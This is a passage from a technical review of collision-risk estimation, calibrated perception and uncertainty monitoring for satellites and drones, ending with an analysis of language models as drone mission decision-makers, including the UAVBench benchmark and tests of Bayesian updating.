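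Balch and colleagues accept that a Bayesian analysis could control the frequency of collisions if its prior reflected the actual crowding of the orbits, but they doubted that such a prior would soon exist. Carpenter and colleagues have since outlined how to estimate one from past encounters, and the encounter models behind ACAS X already contain similar information for aircraft. The overlap rule is better justified when operators have no prior they trust, or when a regulator wants a limit on missed collision courses that holds at any level of traffic.

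### The price in extra maneuvers

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman examined about 11,000 encounters involving 12 NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. They counted how many diluted encounters would call for a maneuver under the ordinary rule and two remedies. The ordinary rule calls for a maneuver when the ordinary probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. The maximum-probability rule shrinks the assumed error until the computed probability peaks, then applies the same threshold to the peak. The overlap rule uses a 95% region.

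| Time before closest approach | Ordinary probability | Maximum probability | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

The overlap rule requires 6 to 10 times as many maneuvers as the ordinary rule. Each maneuver interrupts the mission and has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster. Lowering the confidence level from 99% to 90% made little difference.

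Hejduk and colleagues compare a diluted probability to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large parking lot. The cars are probably not side by side, but nobody has checked. The analysts agree that a low diluted probability doesn't establish safety. They still recommend treating it like any other low probability, because satellites already face a much larger risk from untracked debris, which nobody can act on. About 95% of the debris large enough to end a mission is too small to track.

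Balch and colleagues call this an ill-advised tolerance of blind risk, because it treats an encounter that nobody can assess like one known to be safe. Their objection is fair where better tracking is available. An unavoidable risk from small debris doesn't by itself justify accepting an avoidable one. NASA's stronger argument is the burden of the maneuvers. The counts measure only that burden, so they can't show how many collisions either remedy would prevent.

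A larger comparison gave similar results. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues applied a test of the miss distance, closely related to the confidence distribution, to 76,225 real encounters. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 for both measures, the test flagged 11,576 encounters and the collision probability flagged 315. When the group artificially cut all position errors to a tenth of their size, the test flagged only 1,791, so most of the extra alarms came from poor data.

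Carpenter and colleagues report that such tests also separate artificial hits from misses better than the collision probability does. This result is evidence against the flat prior more than against Bayesian methods, because a posterior with the right prior and error model gives the best possible trade-off between missed collisions and false alarms.

### Keeping drones apart

Drones typically fly 50 to 200 m apart, compared with about 5 nautical miles for crewed aircraft (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, 2025), so the same position error matters far more for drones. Still, good satellite navigation locates a drone to within a few meters, and dilution sets in only when the error is several times the size of the danger zone. With a protected zone of 50 m instead of a 10 m collision radius, an alarm with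 a 1% risk threshold stops triggering at about σ = 350 m.

Predicting positions ahead of time can produce errors that large. Suppose the position error is 5 m and the error in relative speed is 1 m per second in each direction. The error at the closest point is then √(5² + t²) meters when the aircraft are t seconds away from it. If the estimated miss distance stays at zero, the probability of passing within 10 m is 0.006 at 90 seconds, 0.014 at 60, 0.05 at 30 and 0.33 at 10. The 1% alarm first sounds about 70 seconds before the closest point. That is early enough for a drone that needs 20 seconds to get out of the way, but satellite operators often have to commit to a maneuver about two days ahead, while their errors are still large.

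The choice of maneuver also affects how much noise a drone can tolerate. Rahman and colleagues compared two rules in simulated traffic. One makes the smallest velocity change that avoids the other aircraft's protected zone, and the other pushes the closest point of approach outward. The second prevented more violations under noise and left wider gaps, especially when the aircraft approached each other slowly.

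A planner can also increase the required separation to allow for position error. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), on coordinating aircraft routes in real time, adds an error bound for each aircraft. If the limit is 50 m and each bound is 15 m, the planner keeps the estimated distance above 80 m. The chance of breaking the true limit is then no greater than the chance that at least one error exceeds its bound. This is a simpler form of the overlap rule and has the same weakness. If jamming raised each bound to 1,500 m, the planner would have to keep drones more than 3 km apart.

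A probability alarm also performs worst under jamming, because the error may not shrink as the other aircraft approaches. If σ stays at 500 m, an alarm set at 1% would not sound before impact. The drone can check for this in advance by computing 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²), the highest probability its current data could produce. If that is below the alarm threshold, the alarm cannot sound, and the drone should look for a better measurement or leave the shared airspace if the losses justify it.

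## Testing whether a drone's own uncertainty predicts danger

The collision alarms above need a known position error σ. When a neural network estimates positions from camera images, the error varies from image to image, and nobody has measured it for the current one.

Testers can measure the detection and false-alarm rates of the survey drone's hazard detector on known stretches of route. These rates give likelihoods, which the drone can combine with any prior. A network trained to classify images outputs something closer to a posterior, which already includes the share of hazards among its training images. Suppose half of those images showed a hazard and the network outputs 0.9 for a new image. If that figure is calibrated for an even mix, the image multiplies the odds of a hazard by 9. Over the valley, where the prior odds are 1 to 99, the probability of a hazard is then 9/108, or about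 0.08. A drone that used 0.9 directly would divert when it should continue.

This correction works only if the new images resemble the training images in everything except how often hazards appear. Filters that track position have a similar problem, because they need an estimate of how noisy each measurement is. In *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026), which includes tests on recorded drone flights, a network predicts the noise at every step. The filter can then adapt to changing conditions, but its uncertainty estimate is also a learned output that can be wrong.

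### Estimating a network's uncertainty

One common method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network many times and switches off a random part of the network each time. The uncertainty is the spread of the answers. An ensemble measures uncertainty as the disagreement among several separately trained networks. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) classifies both methods as measures of epistemic uncertainty. The paper uses a third method, which adds outputs that predict how large the network's error will be on each image.

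Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a mast as 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 m. The standard deviation is about 1.6 m, and the true distance is 40 m. In a later image from the same distance, low sun hides the mast, and all five networks instead estimate the distance to a pale streak of rock behind it, giving 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 m. The standard deviation is still about 1.6 m, but the mean estimate is off by 20 m.

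The spread in predictions reflects only how the networks differ. Five networks trained on the same summer flights have the same gaps in their training data. Dropout runs have even more in common, since they all use the same trained weights. A predicted error size can also fail, because engineers fit it to errors on the training images. Klushyn and colleagues state that it is specific to the conditions those images cover. Unfamiliar scenes often make networks disagree, so engineers use disagreement to detect them, but networks can also agree on an unfamiliar scene.

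*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) compares versions of a method that bounds a robot's motion errors. The version without image information could adjust its bounds to the robot's speed and commands, but it didn't distinguish familiar ground from unfamiliar ground, so the robot moved equally slowly over both.

### Calibrated perception in flight

Several groups tested calibrated perception for aircraft in 2026. Klushyn and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, apply their method to landing, where a network locates points on the runway and the aircraft calculates its position from them. They measured calibration on a standard set of photographs used for locating people's joints. With Gaussian error distributions, actual coverage differed from stated coverage by about 6 percentage points on average. A Student-t distribution, which allows for more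 large errors, reduced the difference to well under 1 point.

The photographs used for calibration and testing came from the same collection, so this result doesn't cover a change of conditions. The test also left out people the network had missed, because a missed person has no position error to measure. Similarly, a well-calibrated error estimate for a runway corner doesn't measure the probability that the network has mistaken a road for the runway.

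A geometric check can catch some of these mistakes. Four runway corners provide eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the corners can be checked for consistency. If one corner is badly misplaced, usually no single viewpoint fits all four. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses such a check to reject faulty outputs. The check misses errors that happen to match another possible viewpoint, because the corners still fit perfectly.

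Valentin Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, compute a protection level, an upper bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault goes undetected. When this bound exceeds the largest error the operation can tolerate, the aircraft switches to other instruments. The calculation needs a list of possible faults with a probability for each, because without restrictions on the faults the bound would be infinite. The bound is therefore reliable only if the assumed fault probabilities are accurate.

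Calibrated error estimates can also improve control. Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, simulated an aircraft that steers a probe into a basket towed by a tanker. They used conformal prediction to bound the error in the estimated distance between the two. They acknowledge that old and new errors are often not exchangeable in practice, and the bounds then lose their guaranteed coverage.

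A controller that allowed for both this error and disturbances in flight passed through the center of the basket in 45 of 50 runs, compared with 34 of 50 for a standard controller. With so few runs, the true gain could be from about 7 to 37 percentage points. The new controller also made larger corrections, with typical roll commands of 0.48 degrees, compared with 0.22 for the standard controller.

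A planner can also avoid places where the camera is likely to fail. *DroneDiffusion* (Valuev, Zhura and colleagues, 2026) generates a map of glare, overexposure and reflective surfaces from the drone's camera image and uses it to choose a path. The team trained the planner in simulation and then flew it on a real drone. Average camera reliability along the path was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a planner that used only geometry. The collision rate also fell from 14.7% to 7.8%, but this came from a separate step that steers paths away from obstacles, so it isn't evidence that avoiding glare prevented any collisions.

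### Uncertain flights and unsafe flights

A well-calibrated error estimate doesn't show whether uncertain flights are the dangerous ones. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* with about 5,000 simulated flights. The drones ran PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with a module that steers around obstacles seen by the drone's camera. They defined uncertainty as visible indecision in the drone's behavior, such as turning back and forth, so measuring it doesn't require access to a network or a posterior.

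Each flight had three waypoints, two box-shaped obstacles and no wind. A search program repeatedly moved, resized and rotated one of the boxes, favoring layouts that brought the drone close to both boxes and made repeated flights follow different paths. The group simulated each layout nine times and labeled 189 of these flights, from 21 layouts. It also labeled 542 flights from 53 layouts produced by an older version of the program, which looked only for layouts that brought the drone close to obstacles.

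Three of the researchers independently labeled every flight, and the majority determined its label. They labeled a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path that looked likely to end in a collision. They labeled it uncertain if part of the path was erratic or inconsistent. A few early changes of direction didn't count as erratic, since the drone had not yet sensed its surroundings. The researchers disagreed on 10.5% of the newer flights and 6.5% of the older ones.

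| | Newer set | Older set |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and uncertain | 16 | 123 |
| Unsafe but certain | 9 | 15 |
| Safe but uncertain | 16 | 43 |
| Safe and certain | 148 | 361 |
| Share of unsafe flights that were uncertain | 64% (45–80%) | 89% (83–93%) |
| Share of uncertain flights that were unsafe | 50% (34–66%) | 74% (67–80%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat every flight as independent. Flights over the same layout probably tend to have similar outcomes, so the real uncertainty is larger. The same people judged both safety and certainty from plots of the flight path. An erratic path may have looked more dangerous, which would make the link seem stronger than it is.

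The share of unsafe flights that were uncertain limits how many dangers an uncertainty monitor can catch. In the newer set, even a perfect monitor would miss 9 of the 25 unsafe flights, because the drone flew too close to an obstacle without showing uncertainty. The share of uncertain flights that were unsafe is the proportion of that monitor's alarms that would be justified, which is half in the newer set. Both figures are needed to judge a monitor, because it could catch every danger by sounding on every flight, or avoid false alarms by sounding only when a crash is already unavoidable.

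### How early the warning came

Khatiri and colleagues also built an automatic monitor called Superialist. It uses only the heading that the obstacle-avoidance module commands, because a drone with one forward-facing camera has to turn to look for a way through. Its autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, is trained on normal flight, so it reconstructs unfamiliar turning patterns badly. The monitor processes headings in five-second windows and raises an alarm when the average reconstruction error over four windows passes a threshold.

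The alarms matched the human labels for uncertainty well. They flagged 84% of uncertain flights in the newer set and 93% in the older one, and at least 90% of alarms were correct in both. They were worse at predicting danger. In the newer set, the monitor flagged 13 of 25 unsafe flights and 17 of 164 safe ones. In the older set, it flagged 120 of 138 unsafe flights and 42 of 404 safe ones.

The first warning came on average 50.2 seconds before the drone was within 1 m of an obstacle in the newer set, and 42.4 seconds before in the older one. The drone was about 3.5 m away at the first warning, but it often hovered and turned before entering the gap, which made these times long. A drone flying steadily at 5 m per second would cover 3.5 m in 0.7 seconds, so the times may not carry over to faster flights. The averages also exclude the unsafe flights that the monitor missed.

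### False alarms when danger is rare

The search program produced far more danger than a normal operation would, with 13% of flights unsafe in the newer set and 25% in the older one. The monitor flagged 10.4% of safe flights in both. If that rate and the detection rates stay the same, the number of false alarms for each true warning depends on how common unsafe flights are:

| Unsafe flights | Detection rate 87% (older set) | Detection rate 52% (newer set) |
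|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 119 | 199 |

One pilot may supervise up to 20 drones at once, according to Khatiri and colleagues. That pilot would get about two false alarms each time all 20 completed a flight. If 1 flight in 1,000 is unsafe, the monitor could flag at most 0.087% of safe flights for half of its alarms to be real, even at the higher detection rate. Routine flights with fewer obstacles would probably cause fewer false alarms than these difficult layouts, but the study did not measure how many.

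An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. At the higher detection rate, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to about 0.8%. Slowing down or climbing is then worthwhile if it causes less than about 1/120 of the loss it would prevent, but sending a pilot to take over every time might not be. The absence of an alarm is moderately reassuring. It lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,000 at the higher detection rate, but only to about 1 in 1,900 at the lower one.

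### Machine self-confidence

Superialist looks for hesitation during a flight. A drone could instead estimate before takeoff whether it is likely to do the job well enough. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call such an estimate machine self-confidence and divide it into five indicators:

- **User intent:** how well the stated task matches what the user wants.
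- **Model validity:** how well the machine's model predicts what it observes.
- **Solver quality:** how good its plan is compared with that of a trusted planner.
- **Expected outcome:** how likely it is to meet the user's standard, and by what margin.
- **Past experience:** how it has done on similar tasks.

The paper works out only solver quality and expected outcome in detail. For the outcome indicator, the machine simulates the task many times with its current plan and records the total reward, or return, from each run. The user sets a minimum acceptable return. U is the average amount by which runs exceed this standard, counting runs below it as zero, and L is the average shortfall, counting runs above it as zero. In its simplest form, the indicator is

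I = (U − L) / (U + L)

The indicator ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. Suppose 90% of the survey drone's simulated flights end 4 points above the standard and 10% end 6 points below. Then U is 3.6, L is 0.6 and the indicator is 0.71.

Suppose instead that 99% of flights end 4 points above the standard and 1% end 66 points below. U is now 3.96, L is 0.66 and the indicator is again 0.71, although a rare disaster has replaced occasional minor failures. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest variants of the formula that can distinguish such cases. The indicator reaches 1 if all the simulated runs succeed. But by the formula for test flights, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 100 runs without a failure is still 2.9%, and that bound applies only to the simulation.

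A low score can result from a hard task or a poor plan. In the paper's example, a delivery truck must reach its destination before a motorcycle gang catches it. In one case, the truck used the best possible plan but still scored below zero because the task was hard. In another, the score fell to −1 on an easy map because the planner stopped before finding a good route. The solver indicator separates these cases by comparing the plan's simulated returns with those expected from a trusted planner.

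All of this depends on the model used in the simulations. If it leaves out gusts, every simulated flight may succeed while real ones fail. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) uses a surprise index to check the model during the task. The index is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the drone predicted 12 minutes of remaining battery with a standard deviation of 1 minute, but measures 9.5. The index is then 0.012. If the threshold is 0.05, the index is below it, so the drone simulates the rest of the mission again and updates its confidence.

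Their method uses the lowest index among all the quantities it monitors. With ten independent quantities and a threshold of 0.05, at least one index would fall below the threshold by chance in 40% of checks, even with a perfect model. The designer therefore has to lower the threshold as the number of quantities grows. In their simulated and live tests with ground robots, the index did respond to unexpected observations.

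### How operators use confidence reports

A confidence report is useful only if it helps the people who read it make better decisions. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 people recruited online. Participants guided a simulated ground robot across a grid where driving into a crater ended the task. They could steer it themselves, let it drive or abort. In some tasks, they first saw a message with the robot's confidence rated on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". One group received ratings based on 100 simulations of the task, while another received random ratings without being told.

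Participants failed significantly less often with the computed ratings than with none, though they also aborted more tasks. Their trust in the robot rose slightly, but not statistically significantly. They steered more when the rating was bad and let the robot drive more when the rating was good, and they tended to do so even when the rating was inaccurate.

Israelsen and colleagues describe a related experiment in which 255 people approved or canceled simulated deliveries. Approving a delivery that ended in capture carried a heavy penalty, and canceling a delivery carried a light one. Participants who saw both the outcome and solver indicators completed more deliveries on average than the other groups.

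These results support giving operators confidence reports if the reports are accurate. The machines in these experiments could simulate the task because they had a good model of a simple world, but a drone in gusty mountains doesn't have such a model. Since people tend to follow even wrong reports, an operator should compare a drone's past reports with its actual performance before relying on new ones.

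Israelsen and colleagues recommend testing a drone's predictions with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a drone completes 70% of its missions, predicting a 0.95 probability of success every time gives an average score of 0.27, while predicting 0.7 gives 0.21. The score is much less sensitive when failures are rare. If a drone fails on 1% of its flights but predicts a 0.1% chance of failure, its score is only 0.00008 worse than if it had predicted 1%. Counting failures is clearer in this case, because 1,000 flights would produce about ten failures instead of the one predicted.

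## Language models as mission decision-makers

A language model doesn't need a transition model, a cost table or a posterior to decide whether a drone should continue, look again, divert or abort. It takes a description of the situation and returns an action based on patterns it learned from text. It can therefore respond to situations that no engineer modeled, but its stated confidence in an action may not be interpretable as a posterior probability.

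### From flight code to a choice of actions

Early systems differed in how much they left to the language model. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, gave the model a fixed list of skills to choose from. It combined the model's estimate of whether a skill would help with a separate estimate of whether the robot could carry it out (Michelson, Muric and colleagues, 2026, *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*). Suppose a drone's language model scores "fly through the gap" at 0.7 and "look again" at 0.4, and the chances of success are 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.21 and 0.36, so the drone looks again.

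Two systems from 2023 had the model write programs instead. *ChatGPT for Robotics*, by Vemprala and others, turned instructions into robot code, including code for aerial navigation. TypeFly wrote short programs that flew a drone to carry out a task the user described.

*Large Language Model-Assisted UAV Operations and Communications* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places the language model at the top of three layers. A perception layer turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into descriptions, the language model plans from these descriptions instead of the raw data, and a control layer turns the plan into flight commands. If the perception layer reports "possible mast ahead" and leaves out the detector's error rates, the language model cannot calculate that the hazard has a probability of 0.15.

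Emami and colleagues also cite a review of 74 papers and 56 industry projects that included feedback from 52 practitioners, who were concerned about safety, performance and cost. Their feedback suggests that language models are currently better suited to supporting roles than to direct control of safety-critical drones.

### UAVBench

Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2025), in *UAVBench*, built a large test of how well language models reason about drone missions. Language models also wrote the test:

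1. A program picks a mission type, an airspace, weather and a type of drone, and a language model writes a matching scenario in a fixed data format.
2. Automatic rules reject scenarios with missing fields, unsuitable aircraft, waypoints outside the permitted area or drones too close together.
3. A language model describes the scenario in at most ten sentences.
4. A language model writes a question about it, with several options, one correct answer and a reason. Each question belongs to one of ten styles, such as navigation, energy management or ethics.

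This produced 50,000 questions. The published scores come from a validated set of 2,000, with 200 questions in each style and seven options per question.

The rules check whether a scenario is physically plausible and whether a question has the right format. They don't simulate each option to see how the flight would end, so the answer key contains the options a language model chose as correct. If that model made a mistake, a tested model that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

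In one question, a fixed-wing drone is searching for a missing person near an airport. The crosswind grows stronger with altitude, satellite positioning is degraded and the battery reserve is 30%. Two of the options break the altitude limits. The answer key marks descending to 60 m and adjusting the spacing of the search grid as correct, and an immediate return as wrong. With an explicit loss table, the choice between these two would depend on how losing the aircraft compares with abandoning the search, but the answer key makes that trade-off without stating it.

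Ferrag and colleagues tested 32 models. The best, Qwen3-235B, scored 83.55% overall, according to totals that Michelson and colleagues computed from the released answers. It scored 97% on questions about the environment and sensors but only 71.5% on energy management and 75.5% on ethical and safety-critical decisions. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, scored 86.5% on the environment and sensor questions, so they seem easy to answer from the text, although they sound closest to a drone's real problem.

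Some of the low scores are probably poor measures of reasoning. Random guessing would score 14.3%, but Nemotron Nano 9B V2 averaged below 3%. The test limited every answer to 16 tokens (short pieces of text), so a model that begins by explaining its reasoning is cut off before it names an option. The same limit may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Neither Ferrag's group nor Michelson's tested the frontier models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which may score higher than 83.55% on this test.

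### A probability for every option

A structured decision model returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Michelson and colleagues tested four such models on the 2,000 questions, along with 20 configurations of ordinary models that write their answers. They ran them all on a Mac, with no training on UAVBench. The table adds two large models from the original test. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

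| Model | How it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | always C | 25.30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | writes a letter | 66.15% |
| GLiDE 0.4B | option probabilities | 66.30% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | writes a letter | 70.20% |
| GLiDE 0.8B | option probabilities | 73.15% |
| Liquid d1 2B | option probabilities | 74.75% |
| H2O Lightning 4B | option probabilities | 77.65% |
| GPT-5 Chat | writes an answer | 80.15% |
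| Qwen3-235B | writes an answer | 83.55% |

C is the correct answer to 25.30% of the questions, so always choosing C is a better baseline than random guessing. Seven of the 20 ordinary configurations scored below that baseline.

H2O scored 7.45 percentage points higher than Gemma, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 10 points. The lead is real on these questions, but its cause is unclear because the models differ in training, prompts and numerical precision, and the decision models can't lose points by answering in the wrong format. Michelson and colleagues propose a fairer test, which would compare the probabilities an ordinary model assigns to each of the seven letters and take the most probable letter as its answer.

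The probability a model assigns to an option is also different from the probability of a hazard. After one alarm, the hazard probability is 0.15 and continuing is a better choice for the survey drone than diverting, so an ideal decision model offered those two options would give "continue" a probability close to 1. Getting a hazard probability requires a different question, with "hazard" and "clear" as the options.

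UAVBench gives the drone's state in the text, so it doesn't test whether a model can infer such a probability from noisy sensors. The question about the missing person mentions degraded positioning, but the model never receives a wrong position. The test also stops at the first choice, so a bad decision can't affect later ones.

### One model on two computers

Michelson and colleagues then tried to run the four decision models on a Qualcomm RB3, a small robotics board. Three produced no answers there because of problems converting or running the software. H2O ran, so the group gave it the same 100 questions on the board and on the Mac, using an identical model file.

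It got 80 right on both computers and chose the same option on 97 questions. But on 32 questions, the probability of at least one option differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.1718.

Suppose the survey drone asks such a model whether there is a hazard ahead. On the Mac, the model returns 0.17, which is below the drone's threshold of 0.25, so the drone should continue. On the board, the model returns 0.34, and the drone diverts. A shift of 0.17 in either direction can change the action whenever the Mac's figure is between 0.08 and 0.42.

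An accuracy score would not show this change, because "clear" remains the more probable option on both computers. An operator who sets the threshold on one computer therefore has to recheck the probabilities on the drone's computer.

Ordinary models also answered differently on the two computers. LFM2 2.6B scored 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board, but its answers differed on 224 of 1,999 questions. The group reran 20 of these questions three times on each computer, and every disagreement reappeared. The cause may be small rounding differences that build up inside the model, but the group didn't trace it.

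H2O also took a median of 16.8 seconds per question on the board, compared with about 1 second on the Mac. A drone flying at 10 m per second would cover 168 m while waiting for an answer.

### Learning from coin flips

A drone that queries a language model for a new hazard probability after every reading depends on the model revising its answer by the right amount. Coin flips are a simple test of this because the exact posterior is known.

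In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that small open models gave to "heads" as the next word. With no example flips in the prompt, all of the models gave heads a higher probability than tails. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, largely regardless of the stated rate. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better. Example flips worked better than stating the rate, and as few as three brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias.

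The group then fitted a modified Bayesian update to the models' predictions. This update keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, and multiplies both by a factor γ before adding each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating has γ = 1. The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, so the models gave older flips less weight.

Suppose a model with γ = 0.88, close to the fitted value for Llama 3.1 8B, estimates the hazard detector's false-alarm rate from a long record of clear stretches. However long the record is, it counts as only about eight stretches of evidence. The model would put the rate at about 0.12 just after a false alarm and about 0.01 after 20 quiet stretches. At the next alarm, it would put the probability of a hazard at 0.07 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, so the drone's choice would depend mostly on when the last false alarm happened.

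Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviation from Bayes' rule to bad priors and describe the discount on older flips as slight. At γ = 0.31, however, the latest flip carries 69% of the total weight. Their test sequence switched halfway through from a coin that favored heads to one that favored tails, so some discounting was useful in that test.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins with a constant bias. The smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far toward 0% or 100%. A drone using one of the larger models could abort or continue a mission because of a run of similar readings that did not justify either decision.

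### From beliefs to actions

Inferring the hidden state better doesn't guarantee a better prediction. In another BayesBench task, the models saw a person's movie ratings, inferred which of four types of viewer the person was and predicted the next rating. Samanta and colleagues scored how far each answer was from the exact posterior, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100. Llama 70B was closer than Llama 3B on the type of viewer (45 compared with 61) but further away on the predicted rating (53 compared with 28). Some gap was inevitable because the exact calculation used more detailed information than the prompt contained, but this doesn't explain why the larger model did worse on the predicted rating.

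*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between how far a model's log-odds move and how far they should move according to the model's own likelihoods. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to games, using both the beliefs that models state and beliefs estimated from their internal activity. It reports broken links between observations, beliefs and actions.

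Correlation ignores scale, so a high coefficient isn't enough for a model that makes a drone's decisions. A model that always moved its log-odds half as far as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. One alarm would then raise the hazard probability from 0.01 to 0.04 instead of 0.15, and two independent alarms would raise it to 0.15 instead of 0.77.

In the main setup of *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025), a language model chose between two slot machines that paid out 30% and 65% of the time, and learned only from sentences such as "you earned a token". Qwen3-4B picked the better machine 89.2% of the time, while three other models picked it 25% to 38% of the time. Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws a possible payout rate for each machine from its posterior and picks the machine with the highest draw, chose correctly 51.1% of the time.

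This is weak evidence that Qwen3-4B learns better than a Bayesian method. The better machine was number 2, so a model that preferred to answer "2" would also have scored well. The random baseline found the best machine only 31.8% of the time, but a random choice between two machines should find it half the time. That figure is consistent with averaging random choice over the paper's tests with two to five machines, so the baselines may have faced a harder task. The reported reward of 11,150 tokens exceeds the roughly 8,125 expected from 12,500 plays of the better machine. It equals 89.2% of 12,500, so it seems to count choices of the better machine instead of tokens.

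One study of belief updating involves a drone but no language model. In *Human AI Metacognitive Alignment in Agent-Based Drone Simulation*, Sun, Wu and Du (2025) analyzed a simulated search drone trained by reinforcement learning to fly over Manhattan. They combined wind and distance from buildings into one score and measured the delay between a change in that score and a sharp turn by the drone. The delay averaged 1.55 seconds and was shorter for stronger changes. They then used an experiment with 30 people to adjust the threshold at which they inferred a change of belief.

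The study measures how quickly the drone reacts, but it doesn't show whether the drone's beliefs change by the right amount, because it has no correct posterior to compare them with. Sun and colleagues also chose the weights in the score to match the drone's turns, so part of the link between the score and the turns comes from that choice.

### Reasoning models and supplied numbers

Newer models can do the calculation itself. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning and the ability to run code. One test looks for sets of bets that a model should accept at its stated probabilities but that lose money whatever happens. For example, a model that gives "hazard" a probability of 0.6 and "clear" 0.5 should pay 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1.

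Another test, ProteinWorld, uses made-up classes of proteins and made-up experiments for telling them apart, so models can't recall the answers from training. After each experiment, the test compares a model's probabilities with the exact posterior. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and remained consistent over more than ten results. Using code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

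The test gives these models their prior. A model prompted with the survey drone's prior and the detector's error rates should likewise return a probability of 0.15 after one alarm. The drone could also calculate this figure with one line of code.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven frontier models to infer a hidden cause from a set of records, such as whether a source was careful. The test compares two routes to the same probability. Suppose a model says that the wind over a mountain pass is light with probability 0.6, gusty with probability 0.3 and severe with probability 0.1, and that the drone would get across with probabilities 0.98, 0.9 and 0.4 respectively. The chance of crossing should then be

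0.6 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.90

If the model outputs 0.8 when prompted directly, its probabilities are incoherent, and the drone's decision can depend on how the software words the prompt.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap. All the models were nearly coherent on the synthetic problems that stated every number. The gaps grew when the records used words instead of numbers ("most sources are careful") or when a claim depended on several linked facts.

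Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would help. Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, so asking again would not fix them.

A coherent model can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 in log-odds on average, which is about 8 percentage points for a true probability of 50%. With an error of that size, the model would estimate a true hazard probability of 0.25, the drone's threshold, as 0.19 or 0.32.

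*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had language models judge simulated court cases over three rounds of arguments. Large models came close to Bayesian updating by default, but predictable deviations remained even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

### Training on a Bayesian model's answers

Developers can also train a language model to imitate Bayesian updating. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two kinds of training on a flight recommendation task. Training on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model led to nearly Bayesian behavior, but training on the true answers did not.

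The hazard detector illustrates a possible reason. After one alarm, the true answer is "hazard" in 15% of cases, but a single training example shows only "hazard" or "clear", with no indication of the uncertainty. The Bayesian model's answer is the probability itself, 0.15, in every example. A very large set of true answers would contain the same information, but each example would contain less of it.

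The trained model also represented quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers and used them to some extent in its recommendations. When the researchers swapped beliefs between the two trained models, part of the advantage transferred too. This is better evidence than matching answers alone, because a model can match a teacher's choices without representing the teacher's beliefs.

A language model trained this way also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the Bayesian model treats repeated camera frames as independent, the language model will learn to report 0.77 after two alarms even when the second adds no information. The published task involves recommending flights to travelers, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on a drone's sensor reports.

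### Answering without knowing

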